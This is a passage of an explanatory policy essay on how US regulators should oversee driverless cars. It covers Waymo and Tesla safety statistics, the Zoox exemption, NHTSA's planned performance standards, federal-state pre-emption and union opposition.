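Supporters of self-certification can reply that a regulator need not understand every part of a company's software if its cars crash much less than human drivers. The evidence for Waymo is strong. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. These are crashes serious enough that the law requires a report, whether or not anyone files one.

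Comparisons of this kind divide crashes by miles for each group:

$$\text{reduction} = 1-\frac{C_W/M_W}{C_H/M_H}$$

Here $C_W$ and $M_W$ are the crashes and miles of Waymo's cars, and $C_H$ and $M_H$ those of human drivers. The human figures are harder to establish. The human drivers must have driven on similar kinds of road, a condition that Tesla's Autopilot comparison did not meet. People also fail to report many crashes. NHTSA has estimated that police records miss about 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property and about a third of those that injure someone. Researchers who correct for this have to estimate how many crashes are missing, and if their estimate is too high, the software will look safer relative to human drivers than it is.

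Suppose researchers estimate that human drivers have 5 reportable crashes per million miles, so that a 68 per cent reduction leaves Waymo with 1.6. If the true human rate were 4, the reduction would be 60 per cent. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if researchers had overstated the human rate more than threefold.

Insurance claims avoid part of the problem, because people who want compensation have a reason to report a crash. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied 25.3 million driverless miles and compared liability claims with those against human drivers in the same areas:

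| Type of claim | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% |

Liability claims also reflect fault, so a crash in which another driver hits the car from behind counts less against the software. Waymo employees took part in the study, which is a reason for caution, but the institute's result supports the same conclusion.

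Evidence about deaths takes longer to gather. At the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 1.4 deaths over the 127 million miles in Waymo's published safety record, too few for a firm comparison. RAND calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February 2026, would take about 69 weeks to cover that distance. Such a test looked impractical in 2016 but is now possible for the largest company, although its software would change many times during that period.

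Waymo's results do not show that other companies' vehicles are safe. Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, but that figure excludes miles with a safety monitor aboard. Its taxis avoid motorways, and in the 43 crash reports for its taxi service, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph. A good record at low speeds is weak evidence of how the same software would perform in fast traffic.

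Crash rates also leave out cases where a vehicle illegally passes a school bus or blocks an ambulance without a collision. A regulator that judges by results therefore has to count violations and obstructions too, but NHTSA's standing order does not require companies to report them.

### The case for approval in advance

A company has no results until its cars have driven among people who never agreed to take part, as Uber's did in Tempe. If regulators must approve a system in advance, they can find faults before anyone is exposed to them, and the burden of proof falls on the company, which has the data. Under self-certification, NHTSA has to discover a problem before it can act, and a company with thousands of cars on the road has more financial reason to resist. The new UN regulation on driving systems follows the reasoning for advance approval, and American state motor vehicle administrators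 have asked for something similar.

Opponents argue that requiring approval would delay cars that save lives and demand expertise NHTSA lacks. The agency took about eleven months to decide on Zoox's exemption, even though it did not have to judge how well the software drives. Approval can also give false assurance. The FAA approved the 737 MAX before its first passenger flight, and two of the planes later crashed.

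The Zoox exemption suggests a compromise between these positions. NHTSA allowed a limited operation, which it can expand as evidence accumulates. Zoox had 105 cars in July 2026. If each drove as far as an average Waymo car, the fleet would cover about 7.3 million miles in a year. At an assumed rate of 5 reportable crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about 36 crashes over that distance, and software that crashed twice as often would have about 73. That difference would be obvious within months. At human rates, only 0.08 deaths would be expected over the same distance. A small fleet can therefore reveal poor software before it does much harm, but it cannot show that good software prevents deaths.

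Limits of this kind should be neutral between companies. NHTSA promised oversight that would evolve with Zoox's technology, and the libertarian magazine Reason objected that this could let the first company with an exemption shape the rules for its rivals. The agency could answer much of that objection by publishing what evidence any company must provide before it may add cars, cities or faster roads.

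NHTSA may soon lose this tool, because it can attach conditions to Zoox's cars only because they don't meet the old standards, and it is now rewriting those standards. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once the rewriting is finished. A manufacturer could then certify a car without pedals and sell any number of them, without having to file monthly reports or obey a federal order to stop the fleet. Removing a useless pedal is sensible, but the agency would give up its strongest means of controlling driverless cars before there is any federal standard for how they drive.

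### A federal standard for driving

In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project with a consortium linked to SAE International to gather data for the first performance standards for automated driving. Morrison wants tests of "behavioral competencies", the things a driving system must be able to do. The tests must be objective, so that a manufacturer can know with certainty whether its car passes. Companies would still certify themselves, according to Reason.

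Objective tests are fairer to manufacturers than the UN's standard of a competent and careful driver, which leaves much to an authority's judgment. But a company can tune its software to a known test. The Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, so it would have passed an NHTSA test that required only that. A better test would also check whether the car waited until the signals were off, including when a remote assistant gave a wrong answer.

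Morrison hopes to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, but a three-year project starting in mid-2026 would run until mid-2029. Changes to the old standards are further along. A proposal on lighting, for example, would drop manual indicator controls in cars that only software drives. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports that it would also standardise optional cyan lamps to show police and other drivers that software is in control. Comments on the proposal closed on 26 November.

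### Washington, the states and the unions

In the United States, the federal government has long regulated vehicles, while the states license drivers and write traffic rules. Software that drives falls within both areas. Federal law bars a state from setting a different standard for any aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard covers. Because no federal standard covers automated driving, California and Texas have been able to set their own conditions. A future federal standard could override some of these conditions without a new act of Congress.

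Companies want Congress to act sooner. They argue that a car should not need different software when it crosses a state border, and NHTSA shares their aim of a single national standard. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states from regulating the design and performance of automated driving systems, but the Senate did not pass it. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill of 2026, would also restrict the states and raise the limit on exempted vehicles from 2,500 a year to 90,000. Baker Donelson wrote after the Zoox decision that efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled.

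There is a good case for national rules on the design of the car. The case for overriding state rules now is much weaker, because the federal government has nothing to replace them with. California can suspend a company's permit and Texas can suspend its authorisation, but NHTSA has no equivalent power over a car that meets the old standards. If Congress removed the states' powers before NHTSA had a driving standard, dangerous software might stay on the road until a recall or a lawsuit forced a change.

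Unions oppose rapid deployment on grounds of safety and employment. Transport workers' unions objected to the Zoox exemption, which cyclists' and disability groups supported. Jenkins (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, reports that in August 2026 Teamsters California, which represents lorry drivers, sued the state's DMV over its new regulations. The industry replies that driverless lorries can save lives and ease a shortage of drivers. The states' rules are thus opposed both by companies, which want the federal government to replace them, and by the Teamsters, who want a court to review them.

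Driverless lorries came closest to getting a federal law in 2026. The BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion highway bill, would require manufacturers to produce a safety case showing that their lorries are at least as safe as comparable ones with human drivers. It would also require companies to report serious crashes. A House committee approved the bill in May, but the full House never voted on it. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* predicts that Congress will extend the current law when it expires on 11 December and leave the long-term bill to the new Congress, which meets on 3 January 2027. Democrats gained 47 seats in the House in November, and Land Line expects Rick Larsen, a Democrat who helped introduce the bill, to lead the committee. It is unclear whether the new Congress will take up the same text or start again.
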